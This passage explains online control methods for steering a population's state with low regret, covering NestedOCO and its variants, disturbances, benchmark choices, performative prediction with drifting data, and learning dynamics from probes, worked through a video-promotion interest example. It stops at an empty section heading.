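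The construction does not show that √(T/s) is the best possible rate for a gradually adjusting population. Its losses depend directly on particular old choices, such as x₄ in round 6, whereas a loss in performative prediction depends on past models only through the current distribution, which mixes their effects. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, use this by choosing the population's next state directly, even when the dynamics are nonlinear.

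## How can known dynamics be steered with low regret?

The regret bound of Kumar and colleagues requires the loss from keeping one model throughout to be convex in that model, which it often isn't when people respond nonlinearly. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden choose the population's next state first and then look for an action that produces it, so the loss only has to be convex in the state. Chen, Tang and colleagues used the same idea when they chose a click rate first and then a model. This is harder when the population has memory, because its next state depends on its current one and the platform can reach only some states in one round.

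### The population as a controlled system

Control theory studies how to steer a system whose next state depends on its current state and on the controller's action. The textbook *Introduction to Online Control* (2026) describes the goal of online control as low regret against the best policy in hindsight from a benchmark class. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the controller has seen so far.

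In round t the platform chooses an action xₜ, and the population's state becomes

yₜ = F(xₜ, yₜ₋₁),

where F stands for the dynamics. The platform then incurs a loss of fₜ(yₜ) and learns the function fₜ, which an adversary chooses. Each loss function is convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. Actions and states come from bounded convex sets, and the state starts at 0. The platform knows F, so it can calculate what any action would do in any state.

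Brown and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed state:

Σₜ fₜ(yₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y).

For example, let y be viewers' average interest in a type of video, on a scale from −1 to 1. Let x be how strongly the platform promotes such videos, on the same scale, with negative values for hiding them. Interest follows

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ.

This is gradual adjustment with an update speed s of 0.1. If the platform keeps x fixed, interest converges to x. The gap between them is at most 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of at most 9. The total loss from always playing x is therefore within 9L of the loss from a population that was at x all along. In this example, regret against the best fixed state therefore differs from policy regret by at most 9L.

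### Local controllability

When interest is at 0.5, the platform can bring it to any level from 0.35 to 0.55 in one round. Holding it at 0.5 takes x = 0.5, and raising it to 0.52 takes x = 0.7. From 0.9, the platform can reach at most 0.91, because it needs most of its promotion to keep interest from falling.

Brown and colleagues define two versions of local controllability. Dynamics are weakly locally controllable if, from every state, the platform can reach all states within a distance of ρ times the current state's distance to the boundary of the state space. The example satisfies this with ρ = 0.1. When interest is 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 away, so the platform can move interest by at least 0.05 in either direction.

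Strong local controllability requires a reach of ρ from every state, even at the boundary. The example fails this for every ρ, because the platform's upward reach shrinks to zero as interest approaches 1. If interest did not fall back by itself, so that yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ, clipped to [−1, 1], the dynamics would be strongly controllable with ρ = 0.1.

The platform cannot guarantee low regret unless it can keep the population near any given state. Suppose that whenever the population's state is within 0.1 of some y, it moves by more than 0.2 in the next round, whatever the platform does. An adversary can then set the loss to the distance from y. If the state is within 0.1 of y in one round, it cannot be in the next, so the loss is at least 0.1 in at least one of every two consecutive rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the total loss is at least 500, whereas it would be zero if the population stayed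 at y. Brown and colleagues use this argument to prove that regret can grow linearly when the platform cannot keep the population near some state.

Regret can still grow linearly in T even when the platform can hold a state. Suppose that interest lies between 0 and 1 and can rise but never fall. The loss is 1 − y for the first third of the run. After that it is either 1 − y again or y, and the platform does not know which. If average interest in the first third is a, regret is at least (1 − a)T/3 in the first case and aT/3 in the second, so it is at least T/6 in one of them.

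### Choosing the state first

Brown and colleagues call their algorithm NestedOCO, because it runs an OCO algorithm inside the control problem. It first shrinks the state space towards 0 by a factor of 1 − δ. Each round then has four steps:

1. Follow-the-regularized-leader picks a target state from the shrunken set.
2. The platform calculates an action that takes the population from its current state to the target.
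3. It plays that action, and the population moves to the target.
4. It observes the loss function and uses the gradient at the new state to update follow-the-regularized-leader.

As long as every target is reachable, the population's states are exactly the points the OCO algorithm picked, so the usual regret bound applies to them. The proof has to show that the targets are always reachable.

The platform's reach can shrink to zero at the boundary, so the targets have to stay away from it. Suppose that the state space contains a ball of radius r around 0 and fits inside a ball of radius R. Any state in the shrunken set has the form (1 − δ)y′, where y′ belongs to the original set. If v is any vector of length at most r, then

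(1 − δ)y′ + δv

is a weighted average of two points in the state space, so by convexity it is also in the state space. Every state in the shrunken set is therefore at least δr from the boundary, and from there the platform can move the population by ρδr in any direction.

Follow-the-regularized-leader moves by at most ηL per round when its regularizer is 1-strongly convex. Setting δ = ηL/(ρr) makes this bound equal to the guaranteed reach, so the platform can always get to the next target.

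The best fixed state y may lie outside the shrunken set, but (1 − δ)y is inside it and at most δR away. Using the smaller set therefore costs at most δLR per round. If B² is the range of the regularizer, adding this cost to the OCO bound gives

regret ≤ ηL²T + B²/η + δLRT = ηL²T(1 + R/(ρr)) + B²/η.

With the best step size, this becomes Theorem 1 of the paper:

regret ≤ 2LB · √(T(1 + R/(ρr))).

If the platform could pick any state in any round, the bound would be 2LB√T. The dynamics multiply it by √(1 + R/(ρr)).

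In the example, r and R are both 1, so this factor is √11, or about 3.3. With L = 1, the regularizer y²/2 and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 469, or 0.047 per round. The total would be 141 for a platform that could pick states freely. About 213 of the 469 comes from shrinking the state space. If ρ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the bound would be about 1,421.

The step size here is 0.0021 and the margin δ is 0.021, so the targets stay between −0.979 and 0.979. Raising interest by a full step at the upper end requires x = 1, the strongest promotion available. With a smaller margin, some targets would be unreachable.

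Suppose the loss is |y − 0.5| in every round. NestedOCO then raises interest by 0.0021 per round and reaches 0.5 after about 235 rounds, with a total regret of about 69. A platform that knew the target in advance could reach it in 7 rounds. The small steps protect NestedOCO against adversaries that change the target.

Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, contrast regret bounds with adaptive control, where engineers try to prove that the system's state stays bounded and its error shrinks to zero. NestedOCO keeps the state bounded by design. But a regret of 469 could still include more than 200 rounds in which the loss exceeds that of the best state by 2, the largest possible gap.

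### Finding the action

Step 2 can be the hardest part of the algorithm, because the platform has to choose the action x that minimises the distance between F(x, y) and the target, and for general dynamics this problem is not convex. Brown and colleagues assume that the platform has an oracle, a subroutine that solves any such problem, and call it once per round. Their theorem therefore bounds the regret and the number of oracle calls, but not the computing time.

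The platform does not need an oracle if the dynamics are action-linear, which means that for each fixed state y the next state is

A_y x + b_y.

The matrix A_y and the vector b_y can depend on y in any way. Finding the action is then a least-squares problem, which is convex and easy to solve.

For example, viewers with extreme tastes might be harder to influence, so that

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1(1 − yₜ₋₁²)xₜ.

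These dynamics are nonlinear in the state but linear in the action. Moving the state from 0.5 to 0.52 takes an action of x = 0.02/0.075, or about 0.27. The dynamics are weakly locally controllable with ρ = 0.1, because 1 − y² is never smaller than the distance to the boundary, 1 − |y|.

Brown and colleagues prove local controllability in several dimensions for dynamics of the form y + A_y x, under a condition on the smallest eigenvalue of A_y. Their proof works when A_y is symmetric, but in general it needs the same condition on the smallest singular value, which measures how much the matrix can shrink a vector.

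NestedOCO also works when the dynamics are only approximately action-linear near the action that holds the current state. It takes small steps, so the platform can use the linear approximation and treat the remaining error as a small disturbance. The dynamics may also change from round to round if the platform knows them in time. Under further conditions, Brown and colleagues extend the method to adversarial disturbances, unknown dynamics and bandit feedback.

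### Why linear policies can stay at zero

Most research on online control uses a different benchmark. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, studied linear systems,

yₜ₊₁ = Ayₜ + Bxₜ + wₜ,

in which an adversary chooses both the convex losses and the disturbances wₜ. They compare the learner with the best linear policy, x = −Ky for a fixed matrix K. The comparison includes only matrices that make the effect of old disturbances fade at some minimum rate.

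Learning K directly is difficult because the loss is not convex in K. Each round multiplies the state by A − BK, so a disturbance from ten rounds ago enters today's state multiplied by the tenth power of that matrix. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing one stabilising matrix K and learning how to respond to disturbances. Their policies have the form

xₜ = −Kyₜ + M₁wₜ₋₁ + … + M_H wₜ₋H.

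The learner can calculate past disturbances from the observed states. The state is linear in the matrices M₁ to M_H, so the loss is convex in them, and the learner can use an OCO algorithm for losses with memory. With H of order log T, these policies can approximate any linear policy in the benchmark closely enough to give a regret bound of order √T · log T.

Now suppose there are no disturbances and the state starts at 0. Every linear policy multiplies 0 by a matrix and plays 0, so the state never changes. The policies of Agarwal and colleagues also play 0, since there are no disturbances to respond to. If the loss in the interest example is (y − 0.5)², each of these policies loses 0.25 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. An algorithm that always played 0 would have zero regret against the best linear policy.

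Brown and colleagues proved that the gap can grow linearly with T even if the platform could reach the best state in the first round. They instead propose state-targeting policies, which always choose the action that brings the next state as close as possible to a fixed target. For a target of 0.5, the policy is x = 5 − 9y, clipped to [−1, 1]. It reaches the target in round 7 and has a total loss of about 0.34. Its advantage over a linear policy comes from the constant 5, since a linear policy has no constant term. In general, the best state-targeting policy has a total loss within about √(T/ρ) of the best fixed state's.

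Linear policies come from a classical problem with fixed quadratic costs and an unlimited horizon, where they are optimal. In *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, Hebbar and Langbort (2025) argue that linear policies are a poor benchmark for general convex costs because they pull the system towards 0 even if every cost function has its minimum elsewhere. In 20 simulations with random targets and disturbances, the best fixed action consistently had a lower total cost than the best policy of the type that Agarwal and colleagues use.

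### Letting the state catch up

Hebbar and Langbort also compete with the best steady state, but their method does not have to reach its target in one round. Online gradient descent picks the target, and the controller plays the action that would hold the system there. In the interest example, the controller plays 0.52 for a target of 0.52, which moves interest from 0.5 to only 0.502. NestedOCO would play 0.7 and reach the target in one round.

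Hebbar and Langbort prove a general bound that grows like √T and comes to about 4,490 for this example over 10,000 rounds. A direct calculation gives a much lower bound. If follow-the-regularized-leader picks the targets, using the loss functions' gradients at those targets, interest is never more than 9η behind its target, so the lag adds at most 9η to the regret per round. Allowing this lag also removes the need for a margin at the boundary, which adds 10η per round to NestedOCO's regret. The bound is then about 447, slightly below NestedOCO's 469, so exact steering has no advantage here.

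NestedOCO helps when the state does not settle by itself. If yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ, the platform can hold interest at any level by playing 0, so a controller that only plays actions that hold interest steady never changes it. For linear systems, Hebbar and Langbort suggest first adding feedback to make the system stable. NestedOCO works without this step and also handles nonlinear dynamics.

Some nonlinear methods rely on contraction instead, meaning that trajectories from any two starting states approach each other exponentially fast under the same policy. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this condition but describes it as conservative and sometimes hard to verify. Even when the condition holds, the local regret guarantee does not rule out the method getting stuck in a bad local minimum. Contraction does not imply controllability,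 or the reverse. The dynamics yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ are contractive but give the platform no influence, while yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ is controllable but not contractive.

### Steering a population of data

Brown and colleagues apply NestedOCO to performative prediction by treating the deployed model θ as the action. The data adjust gradually at update speed s. Each round's new responses are a state yₜ = F(θₜ, yₜ₋₁) plus random noise that does not depend on the model.

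Unlike in the setting of Kumar and colleagues, these responses can depend nonlinearly on earlier ones. The result requires F to be locally controllable. Each model must be able to hold exactly one state constant, and the two must be linearly related. The platform must also know F and be able to sample the noise.

Suppose new responses move only a tenth of the way from the previous state towards 0.25θ. If the platform has long been promoting videos at level 4/3, the state is 1/3. Raising it to 0.34 in one round takes a promotion level of 1.6, and keeping it there afterwards takes only 1.36.

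The loss in this setting depends on both the model and the data, while NestedOCO needs a loss that depends only on the state. Brown and colleagues therefore use a substitute. The substitute loss of state y is the expected loss of the model that holds y, on data that have fully settled there. It differs from the actual loss for two reasons. The platform has to deploy a slightly different model to move the population, such as 1.6 instead of 1.36, and some of the data still reflect older states. Both errors are proportional to NestedOCO's step size, so small steps keep them small. Theorem 6 gives a regret of order

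√(T(1/ρ + 1/s)).

The slower of the two adjustments accounts for most of the regret. If constants are ignored, the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,050 when ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.01. Raising ρ to 1 would only reduce this to about 1,005, while raising s to 0.1 would reduce it to about 450.

Brown and colleagues call their benchmark the best performatively stable classifier, but by "stable" they mean that the population has finished reacting to a fixed model, though retraining might still change that model. Perdomo and colleagues would call this benchmark the performatively optimal model, so the original promotion platform would be compared with level 2 rather than 4/3.

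As with the bound of Kumar and colleagues, the proof only requires the substitute loss to be convex, so it works for the promotion loss.

### When actions are costly or too few

The same kind of substitution works for other problems in which the action itself adds to the loss. Brown and colleagues use it for recommendations, pricing and repeated games. In the interest example, NestedOCO's action is never more than 0.02 away from the one that would hold the new state. A platform that pays for promotion can therefore assign each state the cost of holding it, with only a small error.

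But this cost may not be convex in the state. If interest followed yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ², the platform would need x = √y to hold interest at a level y between 0 and 1. If each unit of promotion cost 1, holding interest at y would cost √y, which is concave. Follow-the-regularized-leader has no guarantee for such a loss, even though the platform can steer interest easily.

NestedOCO also needs at least as many action dimensions as state dimensions. Suppose that the platform has a single setting x, which influences interest in football and half as strongly in cooking:

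next interest = 0.9 × current interest + 0.1 × (x, x/2).

From any state, the platform can reach only points on a line, and it can hold only states of the form (x, x/2).

Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, enlarge the set of steady states by allowing policies of the form x = −Ky + v, with v bounded. The enlarged set need not be convex, so they choose targets using randomly perturbed losses and a non-convex oracle. They also keep each policy for a batch of rounds, because switching too quickly between stable policies can make the system unstable. Their algorithm has expected regret of order √T.

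Feedback lets the platform hold states that need an action larger than the limit on v, and it stabilises states that the population would otherwise drift away from. Beyond this, it does not add to the combinations of football and cooking that the platform can hold, because −Ky + v is constant once the state stops changing, and the same constant action without feedback would keep the population in that state.

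### When a cycle beats every fixed state

The best fixed state can be a weak benchmark if conditions change. Suppose the loss in the interest example is |y − 0.5| for 100 rounds, then |y + 0.5| for the next 100, and so on. No fixed state has an average loss below 0.5. A platform that knows the schedule can move interest from one target to the other in 11 rounds by playing 1 or −1, losing about 3.8 per switch. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 380, while the best fixed state loses 5,000. NestedOCO's guarantee allows a loss of up to 5,469.

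One remedy is to compare the learner with a changing sequence of policies, as *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021) does. Such bounds usually depend on the particular problem and, as Hebbar and colleagues point out, often grow with the total movement of the best sequence. They are therefore most useful when the best policy changes slowly or rarely.

*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) allows the benchmark to be any list of N policies, including nonlinear and history-dependent ones. The platform knows the dynamics and sees the full loss functions, so it can simulate the states and actions that each policy would have produced. It gives more weight to policies with lower losses, averages their simulated states and actions, and steers the population towards that average. When the weights change, the population takes time to catch up,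 and Xu adds the extra loss from this delay to the ordinary regret of learning the weights.

If the simulated states stay within a bounded distance of one another and the recovery losses are bounded, total regret over T rounds with a list of N cycles is of order √(T log N). No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. For a million cycles and 10,000 rounds, that is about 370, ignoring constants. The platform has to put a good cycle on the list in advance, and the dynamics have to be linear.

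## What do outside shocks and drift cost?

NestedOCO, which steers a population from one target state to the next, relies on the population landing exactly where the dynamics predict. But a news story can change viewers' interest overnight, and a competitor can draw some of them away. In their work on nonlinear control, Brown and colleagues model such events as disturbances. The state in round t becomes

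yₜ = F(xₜ, yₜ₋₁) + wₜ,

where an adversary picks the disturbance wₜ. The total size of all disturbances is E. How much they cost depends mainly on whether the platform can undo one push before the next arrives.

### How small pushes can trap a population

Suppose viewers with strong tastes are harder to influence, so that interest between −1 and 1 follows

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1(1 − |yₜ₋₁|)xₜ + wₜ.

With promotion between −1 and 1, the platform can move interest by a tenth of its distance to the nearer end of the scale. These dynamics are therefore weakly locally controllable with ρ = 0.1.

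When interest is 0.5, that distance is also 0.5. A push of size w towards 1 reduces it to 0.5 − w, so the platform can bring interest back by at most 0.1(0.5 − w) in the next round. This covers the push only if w is at most 0.05/1.1, or about 0.045. In general, a platform at a distance b from the boundary can guarantee to undo a push in one round if

ρ(b − w) ≥ w, which means w ≤ ρb/(1 + ρ).

Brown and colleagues proved that regret changes sharply at this threshold. For example, suppose the loss is |y| and the adversary can push interest by up to a tenth of its distance to the boundary, slightly more than the threshold of one eleventh. Each round, the platform can multiply the distance by at most 1.1, and the adversary can then multiply it by 0.9. The distance ends the round at no more than 0.99 times its starting value, so interest moves towards the boundary whatever the platform does.

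The pushes shrink with the distance, so they add up to no more than 10 however long the run lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, the platform's total loss is at least 9,910, but it would have been zero if the population had stayed at 0. Regret grows linearly with T even though E does not grow. If the adversary could push by only 9% of the distance, the product would be 1.001 and the platform could recover.

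The trap arises because the platform loses its influence near the boundary. It does not arise if interest fades on its own, as in yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ. In this model, a push shrinks by 10% per round even if the platform ignores it, so with the same loss function it adds at most 10 times its size to the total loss.

### Undoing each push in the next round

For disturbances below the threshold, Brown and colleagues designed NestedOCO-BD (for "bounded disturbances"). It runs NestedOCO as if the controllability were qρ instead of ρ, which reserves a share q of its reach for following the targets and the rest for corrections. Each round, it steers the population from its actual state to the next target, then updates follow-the-regularized-leader with the loss at the target, not at the disturbed state.

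The proof has to show that the next target is always within reach. Let b be the old target's distance from the boundary, and suppose every push is at most (1 − q)ρb/(1 + ρ). The next target is at most qρb from the old one, so the platform has to move the population by at most

qρb + (1 − q)ρb/(1 + ρ) = ρb(1 + qρ)/(1 + ρ).

This is exactly the reach that the platform still has after the largest allowed push. Disturbances therefore never accumulate. Each one keeps the population off target for a single round and adds at most L times its size to the loss, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the state. Regret is of order

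√(T/(qρ)) + E.

In the example, with q = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 648 + E, compared with 469 for NestedOCO without disturbances. If the adversary can push by 9% of the distance, q falls to 0.01 and the first term rises from about 648 to about 4,474.

No algorithm can avoid the term E. If the loss is L times the distance from 0, an adversary can push the state away from 0 every round, and each push adds at least L times its size to the platform's loss. Regret is then at least LE, unless the run ends before the adversary has used up its budget E. The published theorem gives the lower bound as the larger of the quantities from these two cases, but its proof establishes only the smaller.

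### Pushes of any size

Strong local controllability guarantees a reach of ρ even at the boundary, so the population cannot get trapped there and the platform can handle disturbances of any size. Brown and colleagues' algorithm for this case, NestedOCO-UD (for "unbounded disturbances"), needs no margin at the boundary, so it uses follow-the-regularized-leader to choose targets from the whole state space. It then moves the population as close to each target as it can.

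If a push is too large to undo in one round, the platform closes the gap by almost ρ per round, because the targets themselves move very little. Only new disturbances can widen the gap, so the target is out of reach in at most about E/ρ rounds. If all states lie within a distance R of the origin, each of those rounds costs at most 2LR, and regret is of order

√T + E/ρ.

An adversary can force the regret in the second term. Suppose that interest follows yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ and the loss is 1 − y, so the platform wants interest to be 1. With a total disturbance of E = 50, the adversary can push interest down to −1 and then cancel every attempt to raise it, using 0.1 of disturbance per round. Interest stays at −1 for 490 rounds with a loss of 2 in each, and the recovery adds about 20 more. Regret is about 1,000, or 20 per unit of disturbance. Below the threshold in the weakly controllable example,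 a unit of disturbance adds at most 1 to regret.

Neither algorithm needs to know E in advance.

### Should the benchmark suffer the same shocks?

If disturbances never stop, E grows in proportion to T and both bounds become linear. Whether this means the platform has done badly depends on the benchmark.

Suppose interest again follows yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ, the loss is |y|, and a coin toss moves interest up or down by 0.05 every round. A platform that steers back to 0 each round loses 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. No platform can have a lower expected loss, because it has to act before each coin toss. The best fixed state, 0, has no loss, so regret is 500, which is also the value of E.

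In linear online control, Agarwal and colleagues use a different standard, comparing the controller with the best linear policy facing the same disturbances. In the example, the policy x = −10y also steers back to 0 every round and loses 500, so the platform's regret is close to zero by this standard.

With shared disturbances, regret can therefore stay low even when E is large. The √T · log T bound of Agarwal and colleagues depends on the size of the largest single disturbance, not on the total. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) proves a bound that grows only as a power of log T when the losses are known quadratic functions. Regret against the best fixed state has a lower bound of order E, so it cannot stay low when E is large.

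Brown and colleagues chose the stricter benchmark because they see disturbances as corruptions of a process that the agents' own behaviour largely determines. Their benchmark also doesn't require assuming, as a shared benchmark does, that the disturbances would have been the same if the platform had acted differently. That assumption is reasonable for the effect of weather on traffic, but less so for a competitor who responds to the platform's choices.

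*Online Control in Population Dynamics* (Golowich, Hazan and colleagues, 2024) applies the shared benchmark to populations. The state is the share of people in each of d groups, and every round an adversary replaces part of the population with outsiders. Earlier methods were compared with policies that would shrink the state to zero if there were no disturbances, which is impossible when the shares must add up to 1. Golowich and colleagues instead compare their controller with linear policies under which the population would nearly settle within τ rounds. The controller must know how many outsiders arrive, which can be calculated from head counts.

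The regret bound is of order τ^(7/2) · √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. With τ = 10 and three groups, it falls below T only after about 30 million rounds, ignoring constants. The simulations are more encouraging. In an epidemic model, the algorithm learned to stop intervening once the population had reached herd immunity.

### When the best model keeps moving

Outside changes can also affect which model a platform should deploy. Demand for heating rises in winter whatever the supplier's prices. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t by a mixture,

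Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where D(θ) is the usual distribution map, Pₜ is an outside distribution that does not depend on the model, and αₜ is its share. The population has no memory, so the data depend only on the current model and the current outside distribution.

Suppose half the viewers in the original promotion example ignore promotion and have an average interest of p. The stable level of promotion is then (1 + p)/1.75, and the optimal level is (1 + p)/1.5. Both levels change with p, so a fixed level may be a poor benchmark.

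Lee and Zrnic therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the platform with a sequence of models that can change every round. Stability regret is the platform's total performative risk minus that of the sequence of each round's stable model. Optimality regret uses each round's optimal model instead. How hard the sequence is to follow depends on its path length, the total distance between consecutive models.

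### Retraining towards a moving target

The outside component makes retraining more stable, because only a share 1 − αₜ of the data reacts to the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that round's stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)κ instead of the contraction ratio κ. If half the data come from outside, retraining contracts for any κ below 2.

But the stable model may have moved by the next round. Let γ be the largest value of (1 − αₜ)κ. If the stable model moves by Δₜ after round t, then

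next distance ≤ γ × current distance + Δₜ.

Adding this up over all rounds shows that the total distance from the stable models is at most (initial distance + path length)/(1 − γ). If the performative risk changes by at most L per unit of change in the model, Lee and Zrnic's bound follows:

stability regret ≤ L · (initial distance + path length)/(1 − γ).

If the path is long, retraining can do worse than not reacting at all. In the example, if p alternates between 0 and 2, the stable level alternates between 0.57 and 1.71. Retraining lags by a round, so the platform settles into promoting at 1.59 when p is 0 and at 0.70 when p is 2. It earns about 0.36 per round, but would earn 0.67 if it kept promotion at 4/3.

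When data per round is limited, the platform also has to decide how fast to adapt. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) analyses stochastic gradient descent when the distribution depends on both time and the model. In the long run, the squared distance from the moving stable model has a noise term that grows with the step size η and a drift term proportional to 1/η². If the noise variance and the curvature are both 1 and the stable model moves by 0.001 per round, then, ignoring constants, the squared distance is about 0.1 with η = 0.1 and about 1 with η = 0.001. The best step size, about 0.013, reduces it to about 0.019, but no fixed step size brings it to zero.

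*Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) gives a similar long-run error bound for problems with constraints. Greedy deployment releases a new model after every data point. Lee and Zrnic could prove sublinear regret for it only when the stable model's movements shrink faster than 1/t, and they do not know whether a better bound is possible.

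### Tracking the optimal model

Lee and Zrnic use two zeroth-order methods to follow the optimal model. Both estimate the slope of the performative risk from randomly perturbed models. The first deploys two models per round, on opposite sides of the current one, and compares their losses. It requires exact measurements of both models' performative risk, and the platform might split a large population in half to get them. The second deploys one perturbed model and needs only one data point.

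With d parameters, their bounds on optimality regret are as follows, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Deployments per round | Convex risk | Strongly convex risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two | d√T · (1 + path length) | d² + Σ t·Δₜ |
| One | √d · T^(3/4) · (1 + path length) | (dT)^(2/3) + Σ t·Δₜ |

Here Δₜ is the distance the optimal model moves after round t. In the strongly convex case, late moves add more to the regret bound because the methods take smaller steps over time. With 10 parameters, a million rounds and an optimum that never moves, the bounds for convex risk are about 10,000 with two deployments and 100,000 with one. A path length of 9 makes both ten times larger. The one-deployment bound is then about a million, which guarantees nothing if losses lie between 0 and 1.

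This bound probably grows faster with path length than it needs to. For ordinary online convex optimization, Cutler and colleagues cite an optimal bound of order √(T(1 + path length)). The proof for the two-deployment method also gives d√(T(1 + path length)) if the platform knows the path length in advance and takes larger steps to match. In the example above, a path length of 9 would then multiply the bound by about 3.2 instead of 10. Lee and Zrnic leave matching lower bounds as an open question.

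The outside component can make the optimum easier to find, even if it also moves the optimum. Under mixture dominance, the curvature of the performative risk is at least μ(1 − 2(1 − αₜ)κ), so the risk is convex for κ up to 1 when half the data come from outside, compared with 1/2 when none do.

### Why outside data helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Lee and Zrnic tested the stability results in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people. They fitted a normal distribution to 1,500 of the records and assumed applicants would change features such as spending and payment history to get a better score, but not their age or marital status. They then mixed in an outside population that did not respond to the model. Its share started at 1 and either stayed there or faded at various speeds.

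When the outside population had a new random mean every round, regret was lower the faster that population's share faded. When it kept a single randomly drawn mean, the order reversed, clearly for retraining but only slightly for the gradient methods. Retraining then had the lowest regret when the share stayed at 1.

The bounds explain both results. If the outside population moves at random, the last round's data predict the next round poorly. The stable model jumps by an amount roughly proportional to the share αₜ, so its path is shorter when the share falls quickly. The bound on retraining's regret grows like √T if the share falls like 1/√t, and like log T if it falls like 1/t.

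If the outside population is fixed and its share stays at 1, the data never change, so retraining finds the stable model in one step. Lee and Zrnic's bound implies a path length of zero only if the outside population and its share are both constant, though they describe it as zero whenever the population is fixed. When the share fades, the stable model moves from the one that suits the outsiders to the one that suits the applicants who respond. The total length of this path is bounded, so retraining's regret is too, though it is higher than with a constant share of 1.

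The experiment measures regret under each schedule against that schedule's own sequence of stable models. The lower regret with a large, fixed outside population therefore does not show that the lender's losses were lower.

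## What if the dynamics must be learned?

NestedOCO can steer a population and undo outside shocks because the platform knows how people will respond to each action. A real platform may have to learn this from data. It may also observe only the loss it incurs in each round, not the loss that other states would have produced. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden treat the two problems separately. Their algorithm ProbingOCO learns the dynamics but is given the full loss functions, while NestedBCO is given the dynamics and only the loss incurred in each round.

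### Learning the response with small probes

ProbingOCO never learns the dynamics as a whole. It keeps a linear model of how the population responds near its current state y,

next state = y + A_y x + b_y,

and updates the model as the population moves. With n action dimensions, it works as follows:

1. The platform starts from an action that is known to keep the population almost still. It plays this action once, then raises and lowers each coordinate by a small amount ε. This takes 2n + 1 rounds.
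2. It fits A_y and b_y to the movements it has observed.
3. NestedOCO-BD, the version of NestedOCO for bounded disturbances, picks a new target. The platform moves there in 2n small steps and shifts each intermediate target by ε, up or down, in one coordinate.
4. It fits the model again to the latest movements and returns to step 3.

Suppose that interest follows yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ, but the platform does not know the coefficients. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.01, it plays 0, 0.01 and −0.01, and interest goes to 0, 0.001 and −0.0001. A straight line fitted to the changes in interest has a slope of 0.105 instead of 0.1, because interest had already shifted between the probes. If the platform now tries to raise interest by 0.002, interest rises by only 0.00195. NestedOCO-BD treats the missing 0.00005 as a disturbance and makes up for it in the next move.

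Brown and colleagues state a regret bound of order √T for this method. Because of the probing, the platform picks a new target only about once every 2n + 1 rounds. Each target then counts for 2n + 1 rounds, which multiplies the main term of the bound by about √(2n + 1), or 1.7 with one action dimension and 4.6 with ten.

The bound assumes that the dynamics do not change over time and that the response is nearly linear in the action, at least close to the action that keeps the state where it is. A_y and b_y may change only slowly with the state. The eigenvalues of A_y must be bounded away from zero everywhere, which rules out populations that the platform can hardly influence near the boundary.

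The condition on the first action appears to contain an error. It lets the action move the population by any amount that grows more slowly than √T, which every action satisfies because the state space is bounded. The proof allows an estimation error of up to C√T in each round, for a small constant C, and over T rounds such errors could add up to far more than √T. Each error must be of order 1/√T to keep the sum at √T, so the condition should presumably require the first action to move the population by an amount of order 1/√T. The probes support this reading, because the algorithm uses the same ε for their size. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of state, probes of 0.01 add at most 100 to the total loss over 10,000 rounds, while probes of 0.5 could add 5,000. The condition is the same in the preprint and the conference version.

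The platform must also observe the population's state almost exactly. In the example, a probe of 0.01 changes average interest by only 0.001. If viewers' interests have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the platform surveys a new random sample each round, it needs about 38 million viewers per round to estimate the slope to within 10%.

### Seeing only the loss

A platform may know the dynamics but observe only how much it earned this month, not the gradient of its loss. For this case, NestedBCO replaces follow-the-regularized-leader with FKM, a zeroth-order method that Flaxman and colleagues introduced in 2004. FKM moves a distance *a* from its current point *v* in a random direction, observes the loss there, and multiplies it by *n*/*a*, where *n* is the number of state dimensions. Multiplying the result by the unit vector in that direction gives an estimate of the gradient.

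In one dimension the direction is up or down with equal probability, so the average estimate is

[f(v + a) − f(v − a)]/(2a),

which is close to the slope of the loss f. A single estimate can be far off. If the loss is 0.5 and a is 0.05, the estimate is 10 or −10, even if the true slope is less than 1. Larger probes reduce this noise but take the population further from where the platform wants it. The best compromise makes a proportional to T^(−1/4), and regret then grows like T^(3/4).

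The dynamics make probing harder, because the population itself has to move from one probe to the next. Two consecutive probes can be 2a apart, so the platform must stay far enough from the boundary to make such jumps. In the interest example, where the controllability ρ is 0.1, the published settings require a margin of 40·T^(−1/4), which is wider than the state space until T reaches 2.56 million.

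With the same losses as before, the published bound is 136·T^(3/4). Shrinking the probe size a to about 0.29·T^(−1/4) reduces it to about 28·T^(3/4) by the same proof. In general, this choice replaces a factor of n/ρ with √(n/ρ). Over a million rounds, the better bound is still about 880,000, compared with 4,690 for NestedOCO, which is given the loss functions.

Faster bandit algorithms, with regret of order √T, exist for convex losses. But NestedBCO only works with an algorithm that moves a short distance each round, because a population cannot make large jumps between rounds. Brown and colleagues point out that some methods reduce noise by sampling from a much larger region.

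### The price of identifying a linear system

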